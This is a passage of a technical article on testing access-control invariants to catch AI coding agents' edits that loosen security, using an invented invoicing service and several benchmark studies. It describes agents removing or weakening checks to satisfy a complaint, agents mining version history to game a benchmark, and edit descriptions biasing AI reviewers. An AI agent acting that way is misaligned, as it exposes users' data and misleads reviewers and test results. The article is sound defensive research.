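# Testing access-control invariants to catch AI coding agents' edits that loosen security

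## What access control is, and how an edit can loosen it unnoticed

Access control, or authorization, is the part of a software system that decides which caller may perform which action on which object. The caller can be a person, another program or an anonymous visitor, and the object can be anything the system holds, such as a file, a bank account or an invoice. Authentication establishes who the caller is, which is neither sufficient nor always necessary for authorization. In the examples in OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a developer guide from a nonprofit software security foundation, a regular user who has logged in still may not perform an administrator's actions, while a visitor who hasn't logged in may open the login page.

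AI coding agents are language models that edit a program's files and run commands with little supervision. They change software, including its access rules, faster than people can review it. An edit that lets the wrong person in often passes all the ordinary tests. One safeguard is to write the access rules as executable statements of what the system must never allow, and to block any edit that violates one. To judge that safeguard, we need a fairly exact idea of what it should catch.

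Access control failures are common. They rank first in OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which draws on data for more than 2.8 million applications. On average, 3.73% of the tested applications had at least one of the 40 weaknesses that OWASP counts as broken access control. That figure is probably low. OWASP cautions that its data mostly reflect what the industry can test for automatically, and automated tests can rarely determine who should have access.

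### Rules, and where they sit

Access rules come in three common styles. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), which presents a language for writing access rules, gives an example of each from TinyTodo, a hypothetical application for sharing to-do lists. A role-based rule lets every member of the admin team do anything. An attribute-based rule lets a user do anything to a list whose "owner" attribute names that user. A relationship-based rule lets a user read a list if that user is one of its readers or editors. Attributes can also describe circumstances. Under the definition that Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) wrote for US federal agencies, a decision may depend on the environment as well as on the subject, the object and the operation. OWASP gives the example of a sales representative who needs to open the customer database at the office during the day, but not at home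 in the middle of the night.

These styles overlap. OWASP classifies "only the user who created a post may edit it" as a relationship rule, while Cutler and colleagues classify their very similar rule about list owners as an attribute rule. The label matters little, since every rule leads to a request being either allowed or denied.

Many applications keep their access rules in ordinary code rather than in a separate list. The TinyTodo function that returns a list shows how fragile this is. It uses four nested conditions to return "AccessDenied" if the caller is not an admin, does not own the list, and is not among its readers or editors. If an edit deletes the first "not", only admins can be denied, and everyone else can read every list. Cutler and colleagues attribute four of the top 25 security weaknesses of 2023 to mistakes of this kind. In such code, the same lines are both the decision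 point (the component that works out whether to allow a request) and the enforcement point (the place that stops the request or lets it through). An agent that tidies the function is therefore editing the access policy, even if nobody asked it to.

### An invoicing service with 84 cells

In an invented example, companies use a service to write and store their invoices. The service has 12 routes, which are addresses in the program that each perform one action, such as "read invoice". Every route acts on one company's data. Each company is a tenant, an organisation whose data must be kept separate from that of other organisations on the same system.

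There are seven kinds of caller: anonymous callers, and viewers, accountants and admins from either the company whose data the request concerns or another company. With twelve routes, that makes a grid of 84 cells, each either allowed or denied. Inside their own company, viewers may use 4 routes, accountants 8 and admins all 12, so 24 cells are allowed and 60 denied. Of the denied cells, 12 are for anonymous callers, 36 are for people from other companies, and 12 are for viewers and accountants whose rank is too low for a route in their own company. OWASP recommends drawing up roughly this kind of grid at the design stage, by listing the types of user and the resources and deciding which operations each type of user needs on each resource.

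A check can be missing at three levels. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark study of how well language models repair such flaws, takes these levels from OWASP's list of API risks. At the function level, a whole route has no check or a faulty one, so a viewer can call something meant for admins. At the object level, the caller may use the route but can reach an object they shouldn't. For example, an accountant changes the invoice number in a request and gets another company's invoice. At the field level, a viewer opens an invoice they are allowed to see, but the reply also contains fields that viewers should not see, such as bank details.

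The grid captures the first two levels but misses the third, because a cell records only whether the route allows a request, not what the response contains. The grid is also coarse because each cell covers many requests, and a careless condition could allow requests for some invoices and deny them for others.

### The policy the owners want and the policy the code carries out

Liu and colleagues put this in terms of two functions. Let $Q$ be the set of all possible requests. The intended policy gives, for each request, the decision that the owners want:

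$$P: Q \to \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}.$$

The implemented policy $P_{\text{impl}}$ has the same form and gives the decision that the running code makes. The two can disagree in two ways. The requests that the code wrongly allows are

$$\text{Vuln} = \{q \in Q \mid P(q) = \text{deny} \,\land\, P_{\text{impl}}(q) = \text{allow}\},$$

and the requests that it wrongly denies are

$$\text{Over} = \{q \in Q \mid P(q) = \text{allow} \,\land\, P_{\text{impl}}(q) = \text{deny}\}.$$

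An application has an access-control vulnerability exactly when Vuln contains at least one request. If Over is non-empty, the application is over-restrictive, which inconveniences users, sometimes seriously, but leaks nothing.

An edit replaces one implemented policy, $P_{\text{old}}$, with another, $P_{\text{new}}$. Call it a loosening edit if it opens anything at all, that is, if the set

$$L = \{q \in Q \mid P_{\text{old}}(q) = \text{deny} \,\land\, P_{\text{new}}(q) = \text{allow}\}$$

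is non-empty. Plenty of loosening is welcome. Where $P(q) = \text{allow}$ for a request in $L$, the old code was denying something legitimate and the edit has repaired it. That is intended loosening. Where $P(q) = \text{deny}$, the request has just joined Vuln, and the loosening is unintended. One edit can do both. If the owners have changed their minds in the meantime, $P$ is whatever they want now.

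$L$ depends only on the two versions of the code, so anyone who can run both can in principle find it. Splitting $L$ into its intended and unintended parts also requires $P$. Liu and colleagues observe that web applications rarely document $P$ and that the source code is often its only real specification. If the code is the only record of who should have access, an agent that edits the code overwrites that record too.

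Liu and colleagues call a patch effective if it blocks every request that exploits the reported flaw and adds nothing to Over. A patch can meet this usual definition of a successful repair and still open a different hole.

### The edit to "read invoice"

Suppose the invoicing service starts out correct, with Vuln and Over both empty. A user gets an "access denied" error when opening an invoice and complains, and somebody asks a coding agent to fix it. Perhaps the user's account lists the wrong company, and the right fix is to correct one database record. The agent finds the line on the "read invoice" route that compares the caller's company with the invoice's and replaces it with a check that the caller is logged in, which resolves the complaint.

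| Caller | Routes allowed before | Routes allowed after |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 0 | 0 |
| Viewer, same company | 4 | 4 |
| Accountant, same company | 8 | 8 |
| Admin, same company | 12 | 12 |
| Viewer, another company | 0 | 1 |
| Accountant, another company | 0 | 1 |
| Admin, another company | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 27 |

Three denied cells have become allowed. With a thousand customer companies on the service, every user can now read the invoices of 999 others.

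Tests of all 24 allowed cells still pass, because everyone who could get in before still can. A more careful team might also test that anonymous callers fail on each of the 12 routes, but those tests pass too, because anonymous callers are not logged in. A tester who picked ten of the 60 cells that should be denied at random would hit at least one of the three open ones about 43% of the time. A team could test all 60 in a service this small, but someone has to think of doing so, and real applications have far more routes, roles and kinds of object.

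Whether the edit is wrong depends on what the owners want to allow. If they had decided to let outside accounting firms read their clients' invoices, they would want to allow some requests in the "accountant, another company" cell, and the changed line of code would look the same.

### Why nobody complains

Overly strict access control gets noticed because the person locked out writes to support, but excess access can go unnoticed. Shen (2023), in *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques*, identifies this as the main difference between access errors and other configuration errors, because nothing crashes or slows down and those who gain access have no reason to report it. Shen gives the example of the bank Capital One, which discovered a breach affecting more than 100 million people four months after the initial misconfiguration.

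Peloton, the exercise-bike company, once protected user data with only the "is logged in" check that the agent in the example adds. In *Tour de Peloton*, Masters (2021) describes reporting to the company that anyone on the internet could fetch its users' personal data, including data from profiles set to private. Within two weeks Peloton had quietly changed the interface to require an account. Although this tightened access, anyone could register, so the data stayed open to every Peloton user, of whom there were about three million.

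A code change may have loosened an existing access control at the Australian telecoms company Optus. The communications regulator, ACMA, has taken Optus to court over a data breach in September 2022. ACMA alleges that Optus had access controls on the interface in question and inadvertently weakened one of them with a code change, according to techpartner.news' *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error*. TechRepublic's *Optus and Medibank Data Breach Cases Allege Cyber Security Failures* adds that the error went into production in 2018 after review and testing. Optus allegedly noticed the error on its main site three years later but missed it on a subdomain, where the attacker found it. A regulator's allegations are not proof, but the sequence is believable, and it began before coding agents existed.

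At Lovable, whose product builds applications from written prompts, people did report the hole. Originally, strangers could read both the code of a "public" project and its owner's chats with the AI. The company closed off the chats because, as The Stack reported, it came to think that this confused users. Then in February 2026, "while unifying permissions in our backend", it accidentally opened them again. Outside researchers filed reports through HackerOne, a firm that handles such reports for other companies. The people sorting the reports saw what $P_{\text{impl}}$ allowed, but closed them because they had an outdated idea of $P$ and believed Lovable wanted the chats of public projects to be visible.

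### What a test would have to know

A test's oracle is the part that decides whether the observed behaviour is right. For access control, the oracle has to contain some piece of $P$, and that piece has to come from somewhere other than the code under test. Shen lists three sources: people can write the security goals as formal specifications, people or programs can express them as test cases, or a program can infer them from existing configurations, assuming that most of these are correct. The last takes the least work, but it would also be the easiest for a coding agent to spoil, since rules inferred after the edit to "read invoice" could include the hole.

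A security invariant is a machine-checkable statement about access that must hold in every state of the system and after every edit. It is an oracle for part of $P$, so we can write one without knowing the right answer for every request. For example, all three of the newly opened cells violate the invariant "no company reads another company's invoices". The broader invariant "nobody uses any route on another company's data" covers 36 of the 60 denied cells, but it would not detect a viewer who gained an admin's powers inside the viewer's own company.

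Both of those statements are absolute invariants, which apply to a single version of the system. A relative invariant compares two versions, as in "this edit allows nothing that was denied before", which holds exactly when $L$ is empty. It would catch the viewer with an admin's powers, and it can be checked without knowing $P$. But it also flags every intended loosening, so a person has to review each flagged edit and decide whether to allow it.

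Checks like these, run before an edit goes live, are a backstop. They assume that the agent misread the task and that the reviewer, if there was one, missed the mistake. OWASP calls the general principle defence in depth and tells developers never to rely on a single framework, library or control to enforce access.

Much of the practical work uses two testing methods. Property-based testing checks a general statement, such as an invariant, against many generated inputs instead of a few hand-written examples, so nobody has to think of the accountant from another company in advance. Mutation testing introduces small deliberate faults, called mutants, into the code or the policy and counts how many the tests detect. The agent's edit to "read invoice" would make a good mutant, and a suite that tests only the 24 allowed cells and the 12 anonymous ones would not detect it.

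## How coding agents weaken access control, and what tests, scanners and AI reviewers miss

The best evidence on coding agents and access control comes from the task of fixing known flaws, the reverse of the "read invoice" task. Liu and colleagues collected 46 such flaws from six open-source web applications, including the medical records system OpenEMR and the note-taking program Usememos, and named the collection BAC-BENCH, after "broken access control". For each flaw, they set up the vulnerable version of the application in a sandbox and prepared two programs. One carries out the attack, and the other checks that a legitimate user can still do the task that the flaw affected. They judged whether an attack had worked by checking the replies for planted markers and the database for changed rows.

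The researchers tested two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, both in versions from June 2026. Each agent tried to fix every flaw three times, given a written description of the flaw and how to exploit it. It could read the whole repository but had no internet access. Claude Code stopped the attack without harming legitimate use in 79.0% of attempts and Codex in 76.8%, an average of 77.9%. Chance affected these rates, since Claude Code's ranged from 71.7% to 84.8% across its three runs.

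Eight language models without an agent's tools did much worse, averaging 37.7%. They had to write each patch in a single answer and saw only the files that the official repair had changed. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 30.4% this way, so most of its success inside Claude Code came from searching the repository and correcting its own mistakes. More than a third of the single-answer patches were too malformed to apply. When Liu and colleagues let the models correct malformed patches and ask for more files, the average rose to 66.0%.

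### Repairs that pass the tests and leave the hole open

Across all ten systems and every set-up, 2,735 patches applied and compiled. Of these, 810 failed at least one of the two tests.

| What happened | Patches | Share of the 810 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack still works, legitimate user keeps access | 588 | 72.6% |
| Attack fails, legitimate user loses access | 169 | 20.9% |
| Attack still works, legitimate user loses access | 53 | 6.5% |

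A team that ran only functional tests would have accepted the 588 patches in the first row as finished repairs. Few of those patches can have come from the agents, because the published rates imply that Claude Code and Codex together produced about 50 of the 810 failures and that models working with less help produced the rest.

Liu and colleagues then examined what was wrong with each failed patch. A good patch puts the check in the right place, covers every affected operation, uses a mechanism that works in that application, and makes the right decision about who may pass. Wrong decisions were the most common fault, found in 23.4% of the 2,735 patches and 81% of the 588. Unreliable mechanisms followed at 18.2%, incomplete coverage at 10.6% and wrong placement at 6.0%. The models usually put the check in a sensible place but misjudged whom it should stop. A language model assigned these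 labels. Three doctoral students relabelled 108 of the patches without seeing the model's labels, and their majority view matched 96% of them.

Some faulty patches look reasonable. In the wiki program XWiki, the model Kimi K2.7-Code added a check on whether an account's "disabled" property was 1. XWiki marks a disabled account by setting "active" to 0 and has no "disabled" property, so the new check stopped nobody. The model lacked this information because the definition was in a file outside its context.

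The projects' own developers made similar mistakes. Five of the 46 official patches failed one or both tests. Three, all in Usememos, left the reported attack working. The other two, in OpenEMR, locked out legitimate users. One OpenEMR patch was meant to keep receptionists and other junior staff out of the prescriptions module, but it looked up the permission as "prescriptions" when the system had stored it as "rx", so physicians lost access too. A user reported this eight weeks later, and OpenEMR fixed it the next day.

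A hole in Apache InLong, a data integration system, lasted much longer. In April 2023 its developers fixed a flaw that let users delete other people's data sources, but they missed the same flaw in a second operation, "forceDelete". The remaining flaw locked nobody out, and it stayed open for more than three years, until the developers fixed it in June 2026. Liu and colleagues noticed it only because several models had added a check to "forceDelete" without being asked.

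These results concern repair, and BAC-BENCH does not measure how often an agent loosens access while doing something else. Its agents knew about the flaw and how an attacker would use it, whereas an agent asked to make a page load gets no such warning. The models may also have seen the flaws in training, since most became public around 2022, although their patches rarely matched the official ones. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) looks for traces of agents in the commits that GitHub's security advisories cite, and it describes even the agents' part in real security repairs as poorly understood.

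A team would most like to know how often agents remove or loosen an existing check during ordinary work. The closest studies measure something broader.

### New features without a check

Adding a feature can also loosen access. If we treat requests to a route that does not exist yet as denied, an agent that creates an unprotected route adds requests to $L$.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on adding features, using a benchmark named SusVibes. ("Vibe coding" means describing the software you want and accepting what the model writes with little review.) They chose features that a human programmer had written insecurely and somebody had later fixed. They deleted each feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention security. They then tested whether the feature worked, and afterward ran security tests based on those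 that developers had added with the original fix. The 186 tasks come from Python projects and cover 79 kinds of weakness, many more than access control alone.

The original SusVibes results are for models that are now old. Endor Labs, a security company, runs a public leaderboard that includes newer models, but it uses a 200-task version of SusVibes, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the original ones.

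| Agent and model | Tested by | Code works | Code works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 57% | 11.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | Endor Labs, March 2026 | 62.6% | 17.3% |
| Cursor, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Endor Labs, March 2026 | 73.7% | 13.4% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | Endor Labs, March 2026 | 84.4% | 7.8% |

The agents had become better at making features work, but not much better at making them secure. Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working code for most of the tasks, but only about one in eleven of its working solutions was also secure. In a later snapshot of the leaderboard, reported by the software company Uvik, Cursor with Claude Fable 5 had the best secure score, at 29.0%. The 24 combinations of agent and model averaged 66.6% for working code and 15.5% for secure code. Endor Labs also found agents using the project's version history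 to work out the later fix, and added checks to detect this.

These scores exaggerate how often agents write insecure code in general, because Zhao and colleagues chose only features that a human had already implemented insecurely, so the original programmers would all score zero on security. The gap between the two columns is more informative because it shows that passing the functional tests is weak evidence of security.

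Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test in which the company DryRun Security looked at access control more directly. Three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini) each built two applications from realistic specifications, with no security guidance in the prompts. They submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before merging. DryRun counted 143 security issues in 30 pull requests, 26 of which had at least one.

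Every agent produced broken access control in both applications. Most cases were routes that let anyone perform a destructive or sensitive operation without logging in. In the second application, a multiplayer game, all three agents wrote a correct login check for ordinary requests but did not apply it to the WebSocket, a channel for continuous two-way messages. When the project ended, Claude's version of the game still had an unprotected destructive route that its first pull request had introduced.

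DryRun sells the scanner that counted the issues, and the reported figures include no human team for comparison. The six finished programs had 53 issues in total, so 143 is not the number that remained at the end. The models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) are no longer current. The WebSocket mistake is still informative, because the agents could evidently write the check but left one entry point without it, and the game worked despite the gap.

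### Why "make this work" favours loosening

Suppose a user complains that the code denies one request, $q_0$. Let $A$ be the set of requests that the existing tests expect the code to allow. If no test expects a denial, an edit completes the task whenever

$$P_{\text{new}}(q) = \text{allow} \quad \text{for every } q \in A \cup \{q_0\}.$$

Code that allows every request meets this condition. The condition doesn't limit the size of $L$, so a careful repair and a reckless one both meet it.

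The reckless repair is often easier too, because removing a condition works whatever the reason for the denial, while a narrow repair requires finding out why this user was denied. In the invoicing service, the agent could have deleted the company check instead of replacing it. That would have opened the route to anonymous callers as well, and a team that tested only the 24 allowed cells would not have noticed.

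The opposite problem occurred in BAC-BENCH, where some patches stopped the attack by denying everyone access. If Liu and colleagues had tested only the attack, they would have counted those patches as successes.

Agents could in principle look beyond the stated task and check what else an edit allows. *SecureVibe* (2026), a paper on training agents to write safer code, compares secure and insecure solutions, all of which worked. Agents that wrote the insecure ones were less than half as likely to have planned and tested effectively for hidden security risks. Training that rewarded such planning and testing raised security scores on SusVibes by 11.5 points and the share of working code by 13.6 points. Prompting alone was less successful. When Zhao and colleagues had agents consider the likely kinds of weakness first, or told them which kind to expect, the code became more secure but the share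 that worked fell by 7 points.

People behave similarly. Xu and colleagues (2017), in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, found that administrators introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1% of the cases studied, often by granting more than the expected access. Many changed one setting after another until the error went away. Xu and colleagues put much of the blame on software that gives administrators too little information about why it denied a request.

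The parallel with administrators is only partial. An agent can usually read the code that produced the denial, so uninformative error messages should hinder it less. But it cannot learn from either the message or the code whether the owners wanted that denial. The claim that agents will tend to loosen access when asked to make something work is also an inference, drawn from the nature of the task and from human behaviour. To test it directly, researchers would have to give agents many complaints like the one about the invoice and compare who has access before and after.

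### What pattern scanners cannot see

Many security scanners search source code for known dangerous patterns, such as a function call that runs a user's input as a command. A missing check leaves no such pattern to match. According to Help Net Security, these tools do not trace whether a login check is actually connected, or whether it applies to every type of connection. In the edit to "read invoice", the new line is an ordinary check for a logged-in caller, and it would be correct on many other routes.

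This limits what we can learn from several large studies of agents' edits, because they used scanners of this kind to find flaws. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) examined patches for more than 20,000 real GitHub issues. They ran three scanners on each file before and after the patch, kept the files in which at least two scanners reported something new, and checked the findings by hand. The model Llama 3.3 introduced 135 vulnerabilities, while human developers fixing the same issues introduced 12.

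The newer GPT-5.4 nano came much closer to the developers, introducing three vulnerabilities to their two on a smaller set of 2,294 issues. The agents in the study mostly ran older models. One agent, OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, introduced 44 vulnerabilities on the smaller set, but 35 came from three issues, so an average per patch would be misleading.

Refactoring is supposed to reorganise code without changing what it does, so a refactoring edit should leave $L$ empty. Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, studied 438 refactoring pull requests by agents. In 4.7% of the changed files, the scanner Bandit reported more security issues after the edit than before. Most of these issues were risky habits rather than severe flaws, and developers merged 27 pull requests that had introduced such issues. Bandit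 looks for risky patterns in Python code, so these figures would probably not include a refactoring that dropped the company check from a route.

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven agent systems on security tasks and looked for patches that passed the functional checks but were still insecure. They confirmed 170 such patches in 1,030 runs. In 48.2% of the 170, the agent had left out a protection that the code needed. In another 30.6%, or 52 patches, it had introduced a new vulnerability, and in the rest its protection was inadequate. Some of the systems used a second model as a reviewer, which did not stop these patches. Every system ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The study found candidate patches using Bandit and a formula that flags user input near dangerous operations,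 methods that would tend to miss a patch whose only flaw is a missing access check.

Researchers may report certain flaws most often partly because those flaws are easy to find. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) lists inefficient text-matching patterns, injection (input that the program runs as a command) and path traversal (requests that reach files outside the intended folder) as the most frequent flaws in agents' security patches. All three leave recognisable signs in the code.

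Liu and colleagues describe several tools that instead infer the intended rules from the application itself and flag operations where a check is missing or differs from the others. Such a tool might flag the one route in the invoicing service that doesn't compare companies when the other 11 do. It would have fewer inconsistencies to detect if an edit changed a check that all the routes share. The vendor DryRun reports that its own tool, which analyses how parts of a program fit together, found 88% of the flaws planted in four applications, though that figure covers many kinds of flaw.

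### What AI reviewers miss

A language model that reviews each edit can in principle detect when a check has been removed. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well current models do this. Their benchmark, SecPRBench, contains 265 real changes to nine large projects, such as the web browser Firefox. Nearly all the changes had introduced a vulnerability, and a few were repairs that had failed to remove one. Each reviewing model received the change, its description and the rest of the code, with instructions to look for security failures. It scored only if another model judged that it had explained the actual cause of the flaw.

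Recall, the share of flaws that a reviewer found, ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74% to 76%, and the differences among these three and Grok 4.6 were not statistically significant. The eight models combined missed 23 of the 265 flaws.

These projects are systems software in C, C++ and Rust, and SecPRBench gives no separate rate for access control. The nearest category is logic errors, where the eight reviewers averaged 51.5%, compared with 73.1% for memory errors. A logic error in a browser engine is quite different from a missing company check, so 51.5% is only a rough guide for access control. But both kinds of mistake can leave a program running normally, with no crash to reveal them.

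Recall also fell when explaining a flaw involved more files, from 69.6% for one file to 38.5% for five or more. This is discouraging for access control because web applications often spread their access rules over many files, as Liu and colleagues note.

In 68% of the misses, the reviewer commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. A developer who acted on such a comment could change the right file and leave the flaw in place. Even the four leading models ranked a correct finding first in only about half of cases. Developers also have to read the other findings, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of those were false alarms.

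Tools built for security review gave mixed results. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer of the flaws than the same model in the ordinary Codex program, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's equivalent raised recall by 7.7 points, at about ten times the cost. Using a newer model helped more, with GPT-6 sol finding 24.4 percentage points more of the logic errors than GPT-5.6 sol in the same program. Any rate quoted here could therefore soon be out of date.

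The description of an edit can also sway the reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite research by Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) in which persuasive descriptions biased language models' security reviews. This can happen without anyone intending to mislead the reviewer. The agent that changed "read invoice" would probably call its edit a bug fix, which would accurately describe what it was trying to do.

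### Edits that get little or no human review

Human reviewers are more careful with edits that are described as security-related. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found 1,293 security-related pull requests among roughly 33,600 submitted by five agents to popular GitHub projects. Maintainers took longer over these than over the agents' other pull requests, and merged fewer of them. But the researchers identified them by searching titles and descriptions for keywords, then checking the results by hand. An edit titled "Fix error when opening invoices" would not be among them, and its title would give a maintainer no reason to review it more carefully.

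Even an attentive reviewer can overlook a missing check. iTnews' *AI coding threatens to make common security flaw more prevalent* makes this point about object-level checks. One of its examples is McHire, McDonald's hiring system. Two security researchers could read other applicants' chats by lowering a single number in a request, and they potentially had access to the details of more than 64 million people. This was a conventional mistake, but Sam Shute of the security firm Bastion expects AI-assisted development to make such mistakes more common because the AI does not know who is supposed to see a given piece of information.

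*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) cites figures indicating that 58.2% of agents' pull requests in popular GitHub repositories received no explicit review. The share of GitHub pull requests that began as an agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September.

Correcting a coding agent's mistake does not reliably prevent it from making the same type of mistake in a later session. Guo and colleagues showed three agents, all running the model Qwen3.6, a security test that their code had failed, and the agents fixed the flaw in 85.7% of cases. When given another task in a new session that invited the same type of flaw, the agents introduced it in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

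The agents could keep notes between sessions, but none recorded the fix unless asked. General advice didn't clearly help either, as the rate was 24.2% with all 218 of OWASP's secure coding principles in the prompt. It fell to 16.7% when the researchers restated the relevant principle for the type of code being written. It fell to 6.9% when they spelled out what the code in each task had to check, but only someone who already knows what could go wrong can give guidance that specific.

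## Writing down who must never have access

Somebody has to write such specific rules before an agent can follow them or a test can enforce them. That person needs a list of everything in the program that can reveal or change data, and a decision about who may use each item.

### Listing every way in

The list of routes should come from the web framework, the library that receives each request and passes it to the code that handles it. Most frameworks can print all the routes they serve. People who list routes from memory tend to work from the screens they know, so they miss many routes. MediumClone, a small blogging program, let users open the "edit profile" form only for their own profile, but it did not repeat that check on the route that receives the completed form. Any logged-in user could change anyone's profile by sending a request directly to that route. *Finding Security Bugs in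 Web Applications* (Near and Jackson, 2016) describes this bug and others like it in open-source programs. Attackers could exploit the vast majority of them only by writing a request by hand, because no page on the site would send it.

In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) show that a language model found more access-control flaws when it worked from a list of routes. They collected 30 published flaws from 25 open-source web applications, which had a median of 220 routes and a maximum of 999. They gave the model each application's source code and up to 200 turns to look for them. It found 3 of the 30, and stopped after 59 turns on average, usually because it declared itself finished. The same model found 18 when it went through a list of routes one at a time.

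The researchers built that list by searching the source code for the expressions that declare routes, but it left out three of the flawed routes. They repeated the search with a stronger model, which also missed all three. Even good rules can't catch a flaw on an unlisted route, which is a reason to get the list from the running framework instead. The list also needs a separate entry for each method an address serves, such as reading or deleting.

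Even the framework's list leaves out code that no web request starts. Suppose the invoicing service also emails each company a spreadsheet of its invoices every night. This job is not one of the 12 routes and has no caller in the usual sense, but a mistake in it could send one company's invoices to another. The team has to find scheduled jobs, exports and message handlers where the program registers them, and add them to the list.

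### Finding out what the owners want

The intended policy is usually scattered across the owners' memories, customer contracts, existing code checks and records of past incidents. Shen points out that writing specifications takes great effort and deep knowledge of the system. A team can reduce that effort by keeping the rules few and general and having a program draft some of them.

Duarte and colleagues' full method does this drafting. A language model writes a plain-language guarantee for each route, then tries to describe a request that the code would accept but the guarantee forbids. The method found 19 of the 30 flaws but produced about 77 reports per application. A second model confirmed 51% of a sample of those reports, and a human security reviewer confirmed 42% of a smaller sample. That accuracy is good enough for drafts, but the owners still have to approve each rule. Duarte and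 colleagues note that code that returns any invoice to any logged-in user would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents.

Past incidents lead to good rules only if the team generalises them. Apache InLong's developers fixed the "delete" operation but missed "forceDelete", and a rule about only the reported operation would have had the same gap. The rule "Nobody deletes a data source that belongs to another group" covers both operations.

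These sources will sometimes disagree. In the invoicing service, the contract might allow only a customer's own staff to see its invoices, while the sales team has told outside accounting firms they can log in and read them. An agent that finds both statements has to guess which one applies. The owners should decide before anyone writes code, and record the decision with a date so that nobody later judges a report by an outdated policy, as happened at Lovable. If they follow the contract, the rule that keeps companies apart needs no exceptions.

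### Six forms of rule

Most of the rules for the invoicing service take one of six forms. In the pseudocode below, `allowed(c, r, x)` means that the running code lets caller `c` use route `r` on data `x`.

Tenant isolation keeps companies apart:

```
allowed(c, r, x) implies c.company == x.company
```

This rule covers 48 of the 60 cells that should be denied, including those for anonymous callers, who belong to no company. But if an invoice's company field is blank, some languages will treat the blank as equal to an anonymous caller's missing company, and the rule will hold even when that caller reads the invoice. A second condition, that `x.company` is never blank, prevents this.

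Denial by default requires an explicit grant for everything:

```
allowed(c, r, x) implies (c.role, r) in GRANTS
```

`GRANTS` lists the 24 allowed pairs of role and route, and any pair not listed is forbidden. This rule covers the remaining 12 cells, where viewers and accountants lack the rank for a route in their own company. If an agent adds a thirteenth route, the rule forbids it to everyone until somebody adds a grant. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this principle "fail-safe defaults".

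Their principle of complete mediation is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". As a rule about what the program does while running, it becomes:

```
every access(c, action, x) follows a decision allow(c, action, x)
```

A team can test this rule by recording every access decision and every database access, then looking for accesses without a matching decision. After the agent's edit to "read invoice", the code still checks that the caller is logged in, so a test that only requires each route to run some check would pass. But the edit breaks the rule, because the code makes no decision about that particular invoice. The rule does not require decisions to be correct, so a decision point that always returns "allow" would satisfy it.

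The next rule stops callers from promoting themselves:

```
rank(c.role after the request) <= rank(c.role before it)
```

Harmless-looking routes often let users gain access they shouldn't have. If "update my profile" saves every field it receives, a viewer can add `role: admin` to the request. A viewer might also create a new admin account and log in to it. Under a stronger invariant, only an admin's request may raise anyone's role or create an account that outranks the caller's.

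For anonymous callers, the team can simply keep a fixed list:

```
{ r : allowed(anonymous, r, any x) } == PUBLIC
```

None of the 12 routes is public, so the list of public routes starts empty. A login page would be its first entry. The list must match the routes that are actually public, so the test fails if a private route becomes public or the login page stops working. To make a route public without failing the test, an agent has to change the list, and a reviewer will notice that more easily than a missing line in a function.

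Field-level secrecy covers the contents of a reply, which the grid of 84 cells cannot show:

```
fields(reply(viewer, "read invoice")) is a subset of VIEWER_FIELDS
```

The rule lists the fields viewers may see instead of forbidding bank details by name, so it also covers any sensitive field added later.

All six are absolute invariants, and a team can add a relative one.

### Why secrecy can need two runs

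One run of the program can disprove the statement "Company A never changes company B's data." The test sends requests as A's users and checks B's records after each one. If a record has changed, the program has broken the rule.

A program can break the rule "company A learns nothing about company B's data" even if each of its replies is correct by itself. Suppose a user at A asks for invoice 512, which belongs to B, and the program replies "access denied". If it would have replied "not found" had no invoice 512 existed, the user has learned that B has an invoice with that number. By trying one number after another, A could count other companies' invoices. The leak appears only when we compare the two replies.

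Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave this idea its standard form in 1982 and called it noninterference. Let $h$ be a history, meaning all the requests that A's and B's users make, in order. Let $h_A$ be the same history with B's requests removed. If $\text{seen}_A$ stands for all the replies that A's users receive, then A learns nothing from B's activity when

$$\text{seen}_A(h) = \text{seen}_A(h_A) \quad \text{for every history } h.$$

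A test runs the program twice from the same starting state, once with B's requests and once without, and compares what A sees. In the example, B creates invoice 512 in one run but not the other. The clock and any random numbers have to be the same in both runs, or the replies will differ for reasons unrelated to B.

Strict noninterference is often more than the owners want. If all companies share one sequence of invoice numbers, A can use the gaps between its own numbers to estimate how many invoices the others have issued. A sign-up page that rejects a company name already in use reveals that the name is registered. If the owners accept such leaks, they should list them so that the test ignores only those.

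In a simpler test that needs only one run, the team puts a unique piece of text in each of B's invoices and searches all of A's replies for it. This finds copied data, including data in an unexpected field or an error message, but it would not detect the difference between "access denied" and "not found".

### Testing effects instead of guards

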